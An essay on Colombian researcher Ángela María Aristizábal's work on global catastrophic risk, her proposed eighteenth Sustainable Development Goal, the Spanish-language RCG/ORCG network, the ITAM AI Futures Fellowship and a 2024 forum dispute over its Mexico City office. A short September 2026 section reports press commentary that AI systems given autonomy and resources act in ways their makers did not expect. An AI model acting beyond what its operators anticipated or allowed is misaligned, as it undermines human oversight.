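# Ángela María Aristizábal's work on global catastrophic risk and AI governance in Latin America

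## Her career and her account of catastrophic risk

Ángela María Aristizábal is a Colombian researcher who works on global catastrophic risk, the risk of an event that seriously damages human well-being worldwide, such as a severe pandemic or a nuclear war. Research on such risks has grown in English-speaking countries but remains scarce elsewhere, according to *Introducing the new Riesgos Catastróficos Globales team*, an announcement from a Spanish-language organisation that she advises. Much of her writing tries to bring the subject to readers outside those countries, and in her later work she trains researchers to study the dangers of artificial intelligence.

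She was a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute when she joined the expert network of Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (RCG) at the launch of its website. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the institute at Oxford in 2005 to study humanity's long-term prospects, and it closed on 16 April 2024. By then she had moved to the Instituto Tecnológico Autónomo de México (ITAM), a university in Mexico City. In July 2023, *Announcing the ITAM AI Futures Fellowship* (AmAristizabal and Fernandez, 2023) invited applications for an eight-week programme there on the risks of advanced AI, to run in January and February 2024. Running this programme is her latest documented position. "AmAristizabal" is her username on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for the movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. Open Philanthropy, which funded the programme, lists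 Angela Aristizábal as the grantee.

Her comments on the forum explain why a researcher at an English institute would spend time on introductory articles in Spanish. Replying to a proposal for work at another university, AmAristizabal wrote that there was considerable demand for Spanish-language material and that even short, simple articles could fill an important gap. She suggested workshops where Spanish-speaking writers could practise producing original work. She also wanted those writers to read widely in English, learn the English-speaking community's habits of argument, criticise them and offer new ones in return. Without that exchange, she feared, there would be two isolated communities, one with far more money and decision-making power.

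### Where she starts, and why

No sharp line separates a global catastrophe from an ordinary disaster. Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, who edited the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), offered a rough scale. They considered a disaster that kills 10,000 people or does $10 billion of damage, such as a major earthquake, too small to count, but included one that kills 10 million people or costs $10 trillion, even if some region escapes it entirely. They deliberately left the cases in between vague. Ten million deaths is only about one person in 800, and some other writers reserve the term for events that would kill a tenth or even a quarter of humanity.

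An existential risk is the risk of an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, through extinction or otherwise. Bostrom and Ćirković treat existential risks as a subset of global catastrophic risks. A pandemic that killed several hundred million people would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one if civilisation later recovered. Recovery would also give people a chance to apply what they had learned, which no one could do after an existential catastrophe.

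In *GCRs mitigation*, a forum post of 8 June 2021, Aristizábal (2021) defines global catastrophic risks as those that could kill a significant portion of the population and leave the survivors in greater danger by weakening the systems that make the world resilient. The casualty scale does not include this danger to survivors. On this definition, a global catastrophe can lead to something worse, so a person who cares mainly about extinction has reason to care about smaller disasters too. She then broadens the definition, saying her argument could extend to any foreseeable "tail risk" (an unlikely but extreme event) big enough to move the indicators that governments use to measure development.

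She chose global catastrophic risk over existential risk as her starting point, mostly for political reasons. A campaign against existential risk looked hard to get through international institutions and would leave out other bad scenarios worth coordinating against. Officials might find it easier to begin with risks that seem close and urgent and move on to existential ones later. She also wanted an argument that would persuade people who do not share her premises. Someone who wants to end poverty can see that a pandemic can undo decades of progress without holding any view about humanity's distant future. *GCRs mitigation* therefore presents reducing catastrophic risk as a precondition for other goals rather than a competing priority.

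The post is more ambitious when it discusses the "risk budget", an idea from *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord's book on existential risk. Ord proposes thinking of existential risk as a budget that has to last for humanity's whole future. With a constant 1% risk of existential catastrophe per century, the chance of avoiding one for a hundred centuries is 0.99 to the hundredth power, or about 37%. At 0.1% per century, it is about 90%. Ord calls the present level of risk unsustainable because a risk that looks tolerable over one lifetime becomes intolerable if nobody ever reduces it.

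Aristizábal connects this to an older debate about sustainability. On the "weak" view, a country may run down its forests if it builds up enough human capital in exchange. On the "strong" view, natural and human capital complement each other, and neither can replace the other. She suggests treating safety as a third quantity, one that the world is currently trading away too fast.

The idea is suggestive, and she lists refining it among her next steps. One difficulty is that Ord's budget covers only existential risk, where a single loss is permanent, while her post also applies it to global catastrophes. Humanity can lose ten million people, recover, and lose ten million again. For disasters of that size, the comparison with a non-renewable resource is much weaker, unless each one leaves the world more fragile than before. Her definition assumes that it does, so the comparison depends heavily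 on whether that assumption is true.

A reader of the post wrote that violence is a major problem in Latin America and that he could not remember seeing effective altruists debate it. Aristizábal agreed that she had seen little debate. She found it odd that people concerned with the long term give preventing war a central place, while those concerned with the present mostly fund health. She wondered whether measurement was the cause. A programme against violence is harder to measure than a health programme, so it may never beat the best health charities on the evidence. Long-term reasoning relies on expected value, the size of a benefit multiplied by its probability, so even a small chance of averting a huge loss can justify acting.

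### Failed continuation

On 26 March 2022, RCG published her article "Definiciones: Riesgos y catástrofes globales y existenciales" ("Definitions: global and existential risks and catastrophes"). The title distinguishes risks from the catastrophes that follow if they come true, and global risks and catastrophes from existential ones. The description of the article's content here comes from *Catástrofes existenciales y continuación fallida dentro del modelo de las 3 capas*, an essay Santiago Ramírez Sáenz wrote as a politics student in Bogotá. He cites her article for the idea that humanity can survive and still suffer an existential catastrophe if it ends up in a collapse or a dystopia from which it cannot recover, an outcome called "continuación fallida" (failed continuation).

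On that view, a collapse counts as a failed continuation only if humanity never recovers from it. The fall of one state or region does not qualify, nor does a worldwide collapse that later generations repair. Her post from the previous year comes close to this idea. It quotes Bostrom's advice that humanity should look for a safe path of development, not merely a state in which it could remain for some time. A stable tyranny would be sustainable in the narrow sense that it might last for thousands of years.

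Ramírez Sáenz uses the idea to examine a well-known model of defence against extinction that Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg published in *Global Policy* in 2020. (Aristizábal thanked Daniel, among others, for comments on her 2021 post.) Samantha Pérez explains the model's logic in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2021), a Spanish summary of the paper. Most harmful processes never come close to killing everyone, because people avoid, contain or survive them. To cause extinction, a process has to get past all three defences.

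| Layer | What it should stop | Kinds of risk, by how they get past it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prevention | A catastrophe starting | Natural; from small groups: unseen, accidental, malicious; from large groups: latent, commons, conflict |
| Response | The catastrophe becoming global | Large, leverage, cascading |
| Resilience | The global catastrophe causing extinction | Direct: ubiquity, vector, agency; indirect: habitat, capability |

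How to prevent a harm depends on how many people cause it, whether they know about it and whether they intend it. A laboratory accident with an engineered pathogen is an accidental risk. People used asbestos for years without knowing it was dangerous, and a similar danger on a far larger scale would be a latent risk. In a commons risk, people know about the harm but carry on, each letting it fall on everyone else. In a conflict risk, a large group does harm deliberately, as in war or genocide.

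The response layer concerns how quickly a catastrophe becomes global. A giant asteroid causes global damage at once. A leverage risk passes through a critical point, such as an error in a nuclear system, and grows in very few steps. An epidemic spreads through many steps, which gives people time to act. Resilience depends on how the survivors might die. A gamma-ray burst could strike everyone at once, and a pandemic could spread from person to person. A hostile agent would pursue the survivors on purpose, and Ramírez Sáenz gives the example of an alien invasion. Survivors might also die out slowly because they have lost a habitable environment or the capacity to reproduce and adapt.

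The layers combine by multiplication. Let *p* be the chance that a catastrophe begins, *g* the chance that it then becomes global, and *e* the chance that a global catastrophe then leads to extinction. The chance of extinction is *p* × *g* × *e*, so halving any one factor halves the chance of extinction.

Ramírez Sáenz objects that the model counts only extinction as the final failure. He points out that whatever threatens the species also threatens civilisation, but many things could destroy civilisation and leave the species alive. He argues that the model therefore implies that a failed continuation would be preferable to extinction.

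His example for conflict risk is Nazism. It fits the category because a large movement set out to do deliberate harm. The movement did not aim to end humanity, but to rebuild the whole social order so that only its own people had a secure future. If it had conquered the world, prevention and response would have failed, but resilience would have held, because many millions of people would still be alive and having children. Humanity would therefore have survived by the model's measure. In Aristizábal's terms, it would still have been an existential catastrophe if nobody could ever have overthrown the regime.

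I would not follow him in one further step.

He finds it hard to imagine a conflict that ends in extinction, since no large group wants to die out. But Pérez notes in her summary that people at war mostly do harm as a means to some other end. A war can also kill far more people than either side intended. The gap in the model remains whether or not he is right.

His second example is the falling birth rate. In the model, the loss of a population's capacity to reproduce belongs to the resilience layer, which he takes to apply after civilisation has fallen. Yet births in Spain and Japan, both working modern societies, have dropped below replacement level for social and economic reasons. He says in a footnote that this is only an illustration and that he doubts low birth rates now endanger civilisation or the species. The example is less damaging than the first because the model covers a decline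 in births that did end in extinction. Such a decline would have got past prevention as a latent or commons risk and past response as a very slow cascade.

His point about institutions would matter even to someone who cares only about extinction, because on his view civilisation is part of the defence against it. Resilience depends on hospitals, laboratories, governments and markets, which may be gone by the time a catastrophe is global. He argues that keeping COVID-19 from becoming something worse meant preserving and strengthening these systems.

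Ramírez Sáenz acknowledges a problem with the idea of failed continuation, which is that "dystopia" is a judgement rather than a matter of fact like extinction. Some anarcho-capitalists might welcome the permanent collapse of states, and primitivists might welcome the permanent end of industrial society. Deciding which futures have failed therefore means taking a political position. Requiring that the outcome be irreversible narrows the dispute, because a society that can still change course has not lost its potential, but a committed primitivist would not want a way back. Considering only extinction does not avoid value judgements altogether either. According to Bostrom and Ćirković's book, some conditions, such as permanent and extreme slavery or mind control, are worse than death under several theories of value.

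Aristizábal's 2021 strategy largely avoids this ideological problem, because governments that disagree about what makes a good society can agree that ten million deaths are a disaster. The problem arises with the language of existential risk used in 2022, and it would grow as an international campaign moved from catastrophic to existential risks, the order she recommended.

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg can reply to the objection that they set out to explain extinction, as their title indicates. Ramírez Sáenz concedes that they indirectly admit this limit, and he presents his essay as a way to widen the discussion, not to demolish the model. He has found a limit in the model's scope, not a mistake, but that limit can still mislead anyone who uses the model to set priorities for existential risk as a whole.

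A small extension to the formula adds *f*, the chance that the survivors of a global catastrophe end up permanently stuck. The chance of an existential catastrophe by this route is then *p* × *g* × (*e* + (1 − *e*) × *f*). With invented values of 1% for *e* and 10% for *f*, the term in brackets is about 11%, compared with 1% for extinction alone. Perfect protection against extinction would lower it only to 10%, while halving the chance that a catastrophe becomes global would still halve the total risk. The higher *f* is, the stronger the case for prevention and response over measures that only keep some people alive. The formula still leaves out a dystopia that arrives without a global catastrophe, through political change or through progress that stops for good.

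Ramírez Sáenz asks that future models and initiatives take the difference between species and civilisation into account, though he does not propose a formula. The initiative he names is Aristizábal's proposal for an eighteenth Sustainable Development Goal.

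## The Spanish-language risk network and her proposal for a new development goal

Aristizábal proposed the eighteenth goal in "Desarrollo sostenible y mitigación de riesgos" ("Sustainable development and risk mitigation"), which RCG published on its website on 21 September 2021. At launch, the site had a short explanation of global catastrophic risk, profiles of Spanish-speaking experts and a contact form for people who wanted to work in the field. Its makers hoped to reach anyone who searched for the subject in Spanish. They also planned to promote the site to civil servants who manage risks for the Spanish government, and they invited experts to write short introductions to the main risks.

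Four people designed the network: Jaime Sevilla, an affiliate of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk; Laura González of the Spanish-language effective altruism group; Juan García of the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe; and Jaime Andrés Fernández. In the launch announcement, they listed Aristizábal separately as one of three members of the expert network, with Clarissa Rios Rojas of the Cambridge centre and José Hernández-Orallo of the University of Valencia, so calling her a co-founder would overstate her part. When RCG hired a team in 2023, Sevilla and García formed its board, and Rios Rojas and Aristizábal were expert advisers, which is Aristizábal's last title in the network's documents.

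Aristizábal proposed holding workshops to get more written in Spanish, rather than only asking experts for articles. She thought universities such as UPB in Colombia would be good places to try them, and she wanted the Effective Altruism Forum to define clear spaces for both Spanish and English. Workshops are slower than commissioning people who already know the subject, but RCG had only three experts in its network at launch.

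### The case for an eighteenth goal

Ramírez Sáenz cites the September article for "ODS 18: Mitigación de Riesgos Catastróficos" (ODS is the Spanish abbreviation for SDG). Aristizábal had set out her reasoning in English three months earlier, in *GCRs mitigation*. The English version is more tentative than the label "ODS 18" suggests. She wrote it in two weeks to find out whether the idea was worth pursuing, and she did not draft a goal, although the subtitle includes the phrase "the missing Sustainable Development Goal".

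The UN General Assembly adopted the 17 existing goals in 2015, with a deadline of 2030. Each has targets, and most targets have indicators that track progress. Aristizábal's first premise is that a catastrophe can wipe out gains on many of these goals at once. Using COVID-19 as her example, she argues that someone who cared only about education might have done more for it by funding pandemic preparedness than by funding education directly. On its website, the UN cited the pandemic's effects as a reason to pursue every goal. For the goal on poverty, the reason was that the pandemic would push 71 million more people into extreme poverty. She thought this reasoning was backwards, since the same number is a reason to prevent pandemics.

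Her second premise is that the existing goals cover catastrophic risk very unevenly. She searched all 17 for anything resembling risk mitigation, making what she called a very rough selection. *GCRs mitigation* lists something under 13 of them.

| Threat | What she found in the existing goals |
| --- | --- |
| Climate and damage to ecosystems | All 27 targets under the climate, ocean and land goals, plus others on water, energy and consumption |
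| Disasters in general | Targets on resilience, deaths, economic losses and national disaster strategies |
| Pandemics | One of the 13 health targets, on early warning |
| Failure of food supplies | One target, on sustainable and resilient farming |
| Financial crises | One target, on regulating markets |
| War and violence | Targets on violence, crime and institutions |
| Engineered pandemics and AI | Nothing specific |

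She attributes the imbalance to history. The idea of sustainability goes back to forestry in Saxony around 1700, when mining had consumed whole forests, and environmental damage was the first long-term harm that people could see. But the UN defines sustainable development as meeting present needs without compromising the ability of future generations to meet theirs. That definition isn't limited to the environment, so it covers engineered pandemics as much as ruined fisheries.

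She also places the goals in a longer history of countries agreeing to restrain themselves. In 1945 they set up the UN to avoid destroying each other, and in 2000 and 2015 they agreed on development goals partly to avoid destroying the environment they depend on. Safety from catastrophic risk would be a natural next step. To show why the present goals are not enough, she borrows Bostrom's diagram of humanity as a rocket moving through three dimensions: technology, insight and coordination. She guesses that achieving the 17 goals would move the rocket a good way towards coordination and a little way along the other two. The rocket would still be avoiding only one danger, the climate crisis.

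Her final premise is that international goals unlock money and programmes and let the public embarrass states that fall behind. Her model is climate policy, where environmentalists broke a distant and uncertain problem into many small, measurable pieces. She is less sure of this premise than of the others, and lists as an open question whether the goals set the world's direction or reflect one it was already taking.

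The case for an eighteenth goal needs two more premises, which I have reconstructed because she does not argue for them in the English post. The first is that governments can reduce these risks at a reasonable cost. The second, which is weaker, is that a separate goal would work better than new targets under the existing goals.

### What the Sendai Framework leaves out

The Sendai Framework is the UN's agreement on reducing disaster risk between 2015 and 2030. Aristizábal lists the indicators that the development goals take from it but does not examine the framework itself, so this part of the case is also a reconstruction. On paper, the framework's scope is very broad. According to the *Informe de Evaluación Global sobre la Reducción del Riesgo de Desastres*, the 2019 global assessment by the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, it covers natural and man-made hazards, including technological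 and biological ones.

The gap is in what governments measure. The disaster indicators in her table cover deaths, people affected, economic losses, and the countries and local governments that have adopted a strategy. Counting deaths works well for floods, which happen every year, but badly for rare events. If a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year, there is an 86% chance that it never happens during a fifteen-year agenda, and governments would record no deaths from it whether or not they had prepared. If the annual risk doubled to 2%, the chance of recording no deaths would still be 74%.

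A useful new goal would therefore have to measure preparation. One existing indicator already measures countries' capacity to handle health emergencies, and an eighteenth goal could extend this to threats such as engineered pathogens. Aristizábal does not propose indicators of her own, but she suggests planning over a longer horizon, with governments first agreeing on where humanity should be heading and then working backwards to sub-goals for the next fifteen years. She also wanted to study how scientific bodies such as the UN's climate panel contribute to the goals, to see whether researchers on other risks could do the same.

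### Objections

An eighteenth goal looks like duplication if Sendai already covers biological and technological hazards. The best reply is that Sendai's coverage has not changed decisions enough. UNDRR (2023) reported that decision-makers usually ignore the long-term costs of investing too little in disaster risk reduction, and that public and private investments lack systematic medium- and long-term risk assessments. This shows a problem, but not that another goal would fix it, because governments that neglect one voluntary framework could also neglect another. Adding targets on AI and engineered pathogens to the existing goals might be easier. Sendai and the Sustainable Development Goals both run until 2030, so governments could add those targets when they negotiate the successor agreements.

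Aristizábal herself points out that the goals are not binding, and she accepts that some risks may need binding rules or criminal law, or a different forum such as the G20 or the OECD. She replies that no country wants to be the one visibly failing. That seems right for things a state counts and publishes, such as its emergency plans, but this pressure would do little about a secret weapons programme.

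She also mentions timing, which is a harder problem. A new agenda would start only after 2030, which may be too late for the most urgent risks, most clearly AI.

The proposal also faces competition from urgent needs. In a UPB journal, Montes and Ulloa Ruiz name competition for resources as one reason investment in reducing catastrophic risks remains limited. Aristizábal expected such resistance because people focused on catastrophic risk might give up more present welfare for safety than people in development would accept. Disarmament already has difficulty getting attention within the goals, and she wondered whether development circles see security as narrow-minded or right-wing. She responds that the existing goals already conflict with each other, as when protecting the oceans makes it harder to end hunger.

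Her argument that safety is a precondition for development supports spending on prevention, but it does not settle how much to spend. If a pandemic would push 71 million people into extreme poverty, as in the UN's figure, a programme that cut its probability by one percentage point would keep 710,000 people out of extreme poverty in expectation. If the same money spent directly on poverty would help a million people, a government concerned only with poverty should spend it directly. The case for prevention depends on such estimates, which she does not provide. Prevention looks better if the pandemic would also damage schooling, health and employment, because one programme then protects several goals.

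She also mentions, but does not answer, some people's objection that the goals are a top-down, "Eurocentric" strategy. An eighteenth goal built on ideas from Oxford and Cambridge would be open to the same objection, even with a Colombian author.

The comments under the post give a little evidence of whether the idea persuades people. One reader used it for a discussion with a group focused on the development goals and reported that the event drew them towards effective altruism. Another said that companies and governments use the goals to signal virtue. Aristizábal thought this was worth exploiting, but she also wanted to know how far the goals were merely symbolic.

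### From a website to policy work

RCG became a policy organisation in February 2023 and later took the name Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (ORCG). Its new team chose three priorities. The first was food security in a nuclear winter, when soot blocks sunlight and harvests fail. Argentina and Uruguay could still feed themselves, so planning there might ease shortages elsewhere. The second was detecting epidemics in Latin America. The third was AI regulation in Spain, which the EU had chosen as a testing ground for its AI rules. The team had only three months of funding and spent it on the food work.

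That work produced the organisation's most concrete result in Latin America. ORCG supported the drafting of Argentina's national disaster plan for 2024–2030, and a government commission included its chapter on extreme food catastrophes in a working manual. A chapter in a manual is much less than stored food or a tested plan, but the number of countries with such a chapter would be a reasonable indicator for SDG 18.

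ORCG's approach also avoids the wait until 2030, because it works on national plans and laws that already exist or that governments are drafting now. In its theory of change, ORCG argues that countries have to work together on prevention because most of these risks can start anywhere. It also argues that each country must prepare to protect its own people, because no country can protect all of humanity. Aristizábal's proposal mostly concerns cooperation on prevention.

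The staff published a paper on the EU AI Act, Europe's main law on AI. They judged the European Parliament's draft a good step towards controlling the most advanced models, but found some provisions vague and others inadequate. ORCG said the final law was better on many of these points, though that does not show that the paper caused the improvements. In 2024 the staff helped draft the code of practice for general-purpose AI models under the Act. They also reviewed 36 studies that classify AI risks, and planned a project called the AI Risk Explorer.

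The pandemic team surveyed biosafety professionals in nine Latin American countries and found that they most wanted training and stronger regulation. To reach a wider audience, the organisation reissued ORCG's main report, *Latin America and Global Catastrophic Risks*, with a prologue by former Mexican president Ernesto Zedillo.

By the end of 2024, the funding situation had reversed from 2023, with the AI work funded through 2025 and other areas short of money. Six staff members signed an "emergency call" for support on the forum in 2025. In June 2026, the forum profile of Mónica Ulloa, one of the six, still listed ORCG as her employer. This is weak evidence that the organisation was still active, since people often leave old jobs on their profiles.

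None of this policy work should be credited to Aristizábal herself. She advised the team at its start and commented on a draft of its first announcement. Neither annual review names her, and none of the nine ORCG posts listed on Ulloa's profile credits her as an author.

### The extinction debate of September 2026

RCG's founders had worried that people searching in Spanish would find too little about catastrophic risk. In September 2026, the Spanish-language press covered the subject widely because of events in the United States. Agence France-Presse reported in the Colombian daily El Espectador that an engineer had resigned from the AI company Anthropic and told three American television networks that AI could kill us all before 2030 (*¿Puede la inteligencia artificial aniquilar a la humanidad?*, 2026).

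Juan David Gutiérrez, a professor of government in Bogotá, discussed the warning on Colombian television. In Universidad de los Andes' *¿Puede la inteligencia artificial extinguir a la humanidad?* (2026), he says that companies have given machines so much autonomy and access to so many resources that the machines are behaving in ways the companies did not expect. His concern that some of these actions could do harm in the real world does not depend on a forecast of extinction.

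A more suspicious reading came from Argentina, where Muro (2026) argued in *¿Todos vamos a morir en manos de la IA?* that any warning that AI companies could destroy humanity also advertises what those companies can do. That is a good reason not to take a company's word about its own power, but it isn't evidence that the danger isn't real, because a true warning would advertise the product just as well.

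El Espectador's editorial of 20 September, *No, la IA no nos va a aniquilar, pero hay otros riesgos* (2026) ("No, AI is not going to annihilate us, but there are other risks"), rejected the extinction claim outright, but the editors still called for fast, effective regulation. They worried that a malicious actor could do great damage if companies keep building opaque systems that can act without supervision. Their position does not rule out a global catastrophe short of extinction, which is where Aristizábal had chosen to start in 2021.

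On the same day, the paper carried a report on how to do that. In *IA sin freno*, Ojeda (2026) wrote that everyone agrees AI needs limits, but that putting them into practice is proving to be the real challenge. A day later, *El debate de la inteligencia artificial* (2026), an editorial in the Colombian business daily La República, described optimists and pessimists about the speed of AI as now arguing over whether AI agents have rights.

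Nine days after its editorial, El Espectador ran a story with almost the opposite headline, *La IA representa "riesgos existenciales para la humanidad"* (2026), which gave Anthropic's view. The week before, several AI leaders had called at the UN for greater vigilance, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had pledged to unilaterally slow his company's AI development. If he keeps that promise, the company will give something up, which makes the warning harder to dismiss as advertising.

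## The AI research fellowship in Mexico City

More than two years before those headlines, Aristizábal was training people to study the dangers of AI. She and Jaime Andrés Fernández, who had helped design RCG, ran the AI Futures Fellowship as its two main staff members. Both are Colombian, but most of the ITAM colleagues who worked closely with them were Mexican.

Aristizábal and Fernandez expected most fellows to be between the end of a first degree and a postdoctoral post. Applicants could come from any country and did not need experience in machine learning. Each fellow agreed on a project with a mentor at the start. Fellows usually wrote a research report on a specific problem, but they could also spend the eight weeks learning about a topic and summarising it. The mentor, who could work remotely, spent about an hour a week reading drafts, discussing the research and introducing the fellow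 to people in the field. Staff monitored fellows' time management, motivation and wellbeing, and fellows had weekly seminars and question sessions with experts.

Mentors could also propose projects they had never found time for. Aristizábal set up the conditions for the research, but the fellows and mentors came up with the questions and drew the conclusions.

The fellows worked at Haab Project, a coworking space in La Condesa, an expensive and international part of the city. Their room held about 17 people at desks or 35 for a talk, according to AmAristizabal and Fernandez in *Coworking space in Mexico City* (2024). The organisers offered spare desks and weekday lunches for up to two months to visitors who worked on AI governance or technical AI safety.

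### What the topics suggest about her view of AI governance

AI governance means the laws, institutions and norms that steer how AI is built and used, and the study of them. The announcement gives three examples of what a fellow might learn about, two of them in this field.

One is race dynamics, the study of how competition pushes companies or countries to skip precautions they would take if they trusted their rivals to do the same. The other is compute governance, which regulates AI through computing hardware. Training the most advanced models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, and a government can count or restrict chips far more easily than it can track software. The remaining example, interpretability, is the technical work of finding out what happens inside a trained model. Better methods could eventually help a regulator check a company's claims about its product.

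These are only examples, so they are weak evidence of what Aristizábal thinks, but they fit her earlier writing. In *GCRs mitigation* she treated safety largely as a problem of coordination between countries, and a race is a failure of coordination. The problem of secret programmes weakened her proposal for an eighteenth development goal. Compute governance could help with that problem because a large data centre is hard to hide, though she doesn't make this connection herself.

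The fellowship also began less than six months after its announcement, while the proposal involved waiting until after 2030. It openly named existential risk alongside catastrophic risk, although Aristizábal had advised against starting an international campaign with existential risk. The audience explains this difference well enough, since people applying to study AI risk need less persuading than diplomats.

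None of the three examples is specifically about Latin America. Mexico does not make the most advanced AI chips, so a fellow there who wrote about compute governance would mostly have been writing for governments elsewhere. ORCG instead looked for decisions that governments in Spain and Latin America could make themselves. Latin Americans do have a reason to study decisions made in Washington or Beijing, because an AI catastrophe would also affect countries that do not build the models. But even a good report on chip controls may have no readers in Mexico City who can act on it.

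### The money and the missing results

Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $390,155 to Aristizábal for what it called a global research programme. Mentors received $1,000 each, or about $125 an hour if they gave an hour a week for eight weeks. Even 17 mentors would have cost only $17,000, about 4% of the grant, so their fees don't explain how most of the money was spent.

None of the organisers' forum posts gives the number of fellows, so the cost per fellow is unclear. As an illustration, spending the whole grant on ten fellows would come to about $39,000 each, and on 17 fellows about $23,000 each. But the grant may also have paid for preparation or later editions, and visitors benefited from the office too. The size of the room suggests a small group, since staff and visitors shared it, but a larger group could have used it without fixed desks by coming on different days.

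The organisers' posts also do not list any finished projects or the fellows' later jobs. Aristizábal reported overwhelmingly positive feedback from fellows and visitors, but she was writing while the programme was still running and was defending the choice of office. Fellows could also have liked the office without learning much.

For comparison, *Carreras con Impacto*, a report on a mentorship programme for Latin American students, names individual participants and their projects. The students worked at least ten hours a week for 14 weeks, and each completed a specific product and a report. One worked on genetic sequencing to detect pandemic pathogens and later won a place on a course in genomics and disease surveillance. Outsiders can check details like these, but a few success stories don't prove that a programme works, because its organisers choose which to tell and the students might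 have done well anyway.

In February 2024 the organisers still expected to run the fellowship again. Neither their posts nor Open Philanthropy's grant page mentions a second edition.

### Research, training and community

A programme like this can serve several aims that are easy to confuse. It can get research done in Latin America, by people from anywhere. It can train Latin Americans, which could happen just as well online or in London. Or it can build a local effective altruism community, most of whose members may never research AI.

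The AI Futures Fellowship mainly brought research to the region. It also trained some Latin Americans, since several fellows and visitors came from the region, though this was not a condition of entry. The organisers subsidised places for people who could not otherwise have attended. Aristizábal said that much of her work aimed to diversify the group of people working on important problems in AI.

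The LATAM Research Fellowship, a separate proposal for a mentorship programme in AI safety, made it one.

| | AI Futures Fellowship | LATAM Research Fellowship |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | Early-career people from any country | Latin American students and professionals |
| Length | 8 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Projects | Each fellow agrees on one with a mentor | Mentors design projects and lead teams |
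| Mentor's time | About an hour a week | An hour's meeting each week |
| Scale | No published number of fellows | Seven mentors sought, five in governance and two in alignment |
| Stage | Ran in January and February 2024 | Early-stage idea looking for mentors and criticism |

The LATAM proposal argued that the region has a lot of talent but few ways into established programmes, and it therefore sought to look beyond traditional credentials. If that is the obstacle, a worldwide call for applications has a drawback, because a student from Bogotá has to compete with applicants who already have publications and contacts. The worldwide model looks better if Latin Americans mostly lack contact with people in the field, because a programme restricted to the region would give them fewer foreign colleagues, although its mentors could come from anywhere. The careers of the 2024 fellows would have been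 useful evidence about which obstacle matters more.

The Mexico EA (effective altruism) Fellowship of 2022 was a different programme, meant to build a community. In the discussion under *Mexico EA Fellowship*, its organisers said the money came from the FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. They wanted to connect effective altruists in Mexico and the rest of Latin America with the international community, so they expected much of the programme to be in English.

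More recent work in Mexico combines training with research on local problems. In *Running two AI Safety hackathon hubs in Mexico*, Montalvo, Valdivia and colleagues (2026) describe two simultaneous events that the group AI Safety México held as part of a hackathon for the Global South. They wanted students, engineers and policy specialists to work on problems relevant to Mexico and similar countries, and they published their costs and results.

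### The dispute over the office

The confusion between these aims became public on 14 February 2024, late in the fellowship, when AmAristizabal and Fernandez asked on the Effective Altruism Forum whether other teams or individuals would like to use the office, especially when the fellows were away. They hoped to keep it for future editions. They described the plan as exploratory and had not settled the funding.

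Sandra Malagon, who ran an organisation with Mexican staff and students from across Latin America, replied a week later. She asked about the cost, how the place would look to outsiders, and whether there was now enough room, since someone had told local members in November that there was not. She worried most that the office could become the main workspace for effective altruists in Mexico without suiting the people who already worked there. She acknowledged that she might be very biased. In a second comment, she said that La Condesa and Haab had problems with including local people, and that the city had other excellent places where Mexicans would feel welcome.

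She had started a separate, more detailed discussion the day before. Renting at Haab's public prices would at least double what her organisation spent on space. She also feared that having an address there could harm the organisation's work with UNAM, Mexico's largest university. She asked whether foreigners would really stay away from an office that was 20% less comfortable, and whether local members should have a say in the decision.

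Aristizábal replied on 22 February that the office belonged to a university programme that dealt only with AI. She wrote that it was not an effective altruism space or an attempt to build that community in Mexico, that many fellows and visitors were not effective altruists, and that she would be glad to see others take on the community building. She considered the office worth its price, and in practice cheaper than many alternatives, because Haab handled the catering, furniture and events that would otherwise have required another member of staff. She agreed that La Condesa was more gentrified than other areas, but said that visitors from poorer countries who spoke no Spanish could get around it comfortably.

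The complaints surprised her. She knew of no discrimination during the fellowship, pointed out that Malagon had never visited the office, and asked anyone who knew of an incident to report it. She added that she was proud of a programme with a "truly global focus".

Most of this defends using the office for the fellowship, and that part is persuasive. Malagon replied that she had never questioned that choice. She objected to offering the same office to everyone else, on a forum for effective altruists, when local members had already said they were uncomfortable with it. She wrote that the organisers should make it clear if the space was only for the fellowship.

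She had a point, since an eight-week programme uses an office for about 15% of the year, and an office kept all year would mostly have served other people. The argument about cost doesn't apply here either. Catering and events save money for a team that would otherwise organise them itself, but a small Mexican charity that needs four desks would be paying for services it doesn't need.

But Malagon had herself defended the 2022 fellowship against a participant's complaints, with arguments similar to Aristizábal's. She said that the Mexican community was never its sole objective, and that its organisers had published its cost so that others could judge whether it was worth the money. The next critic asked Aristizábal to do the same.

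Michelle Bruno Hz, another member of the Mexican community, wrote in Spanish on 25 February and asked for the post in both languages. By her account, local members had made an identical proposal a year earlier, Aristizábal had called it unviable, and it was later turned down. She asked what had changed since then. She also pointed to online reviews that accused Haab of classism and discrimination against Mexicans, though none of the commenters described a specific incident. Finally, she asked what made this a university project, since people she knew at the university had never heard of it and some attendees called the office "El EA Hub de México".

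ITAM could host a programme for outsiders without most of its students noticing, so that part of her evidence is weak. The nickname is harder to dismiss, because people may treat an office as a hub even if its founders didn't intend it to be one. Open Philanthropy's description falls somewhere in between, because it filed the grant under growing the community of people who work on global catastrophic risk. That community would include a Mexican chip-policy researcher who had never heard of effective altruism.

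Bruno's request for a Spanish version recalls Aristizábal's fear of two isolated language communities. Votes on the forum leaned towards the organisers. *Coworking spaces*, the forum's index of posts on the subject, shows 55 points for their post and minus one for Malagon's separate question. But an English-language forum with readers around the world is a poor measure of opinion in Mexico City, which was part of Bruno's complaint.

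Alonso Flores, who is Mexican and had not visited the office either, responded more mildly the next day. He thought keeping the room made sense for the fellowship and appreciated the organisers' openness about its purpose. But he would have asked what the Mexican community needed before looking for tenants, because the organisers' decisions could help local projects grow, whether or not that was their job.

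No one replied to him or Bruno in the thread. In June 2026, the answer to Malagon was still the latest comment on AmAristizabal's profile. By then, the organisers had closed the form for people interested in the office, explaining that their plans were changing quickly.
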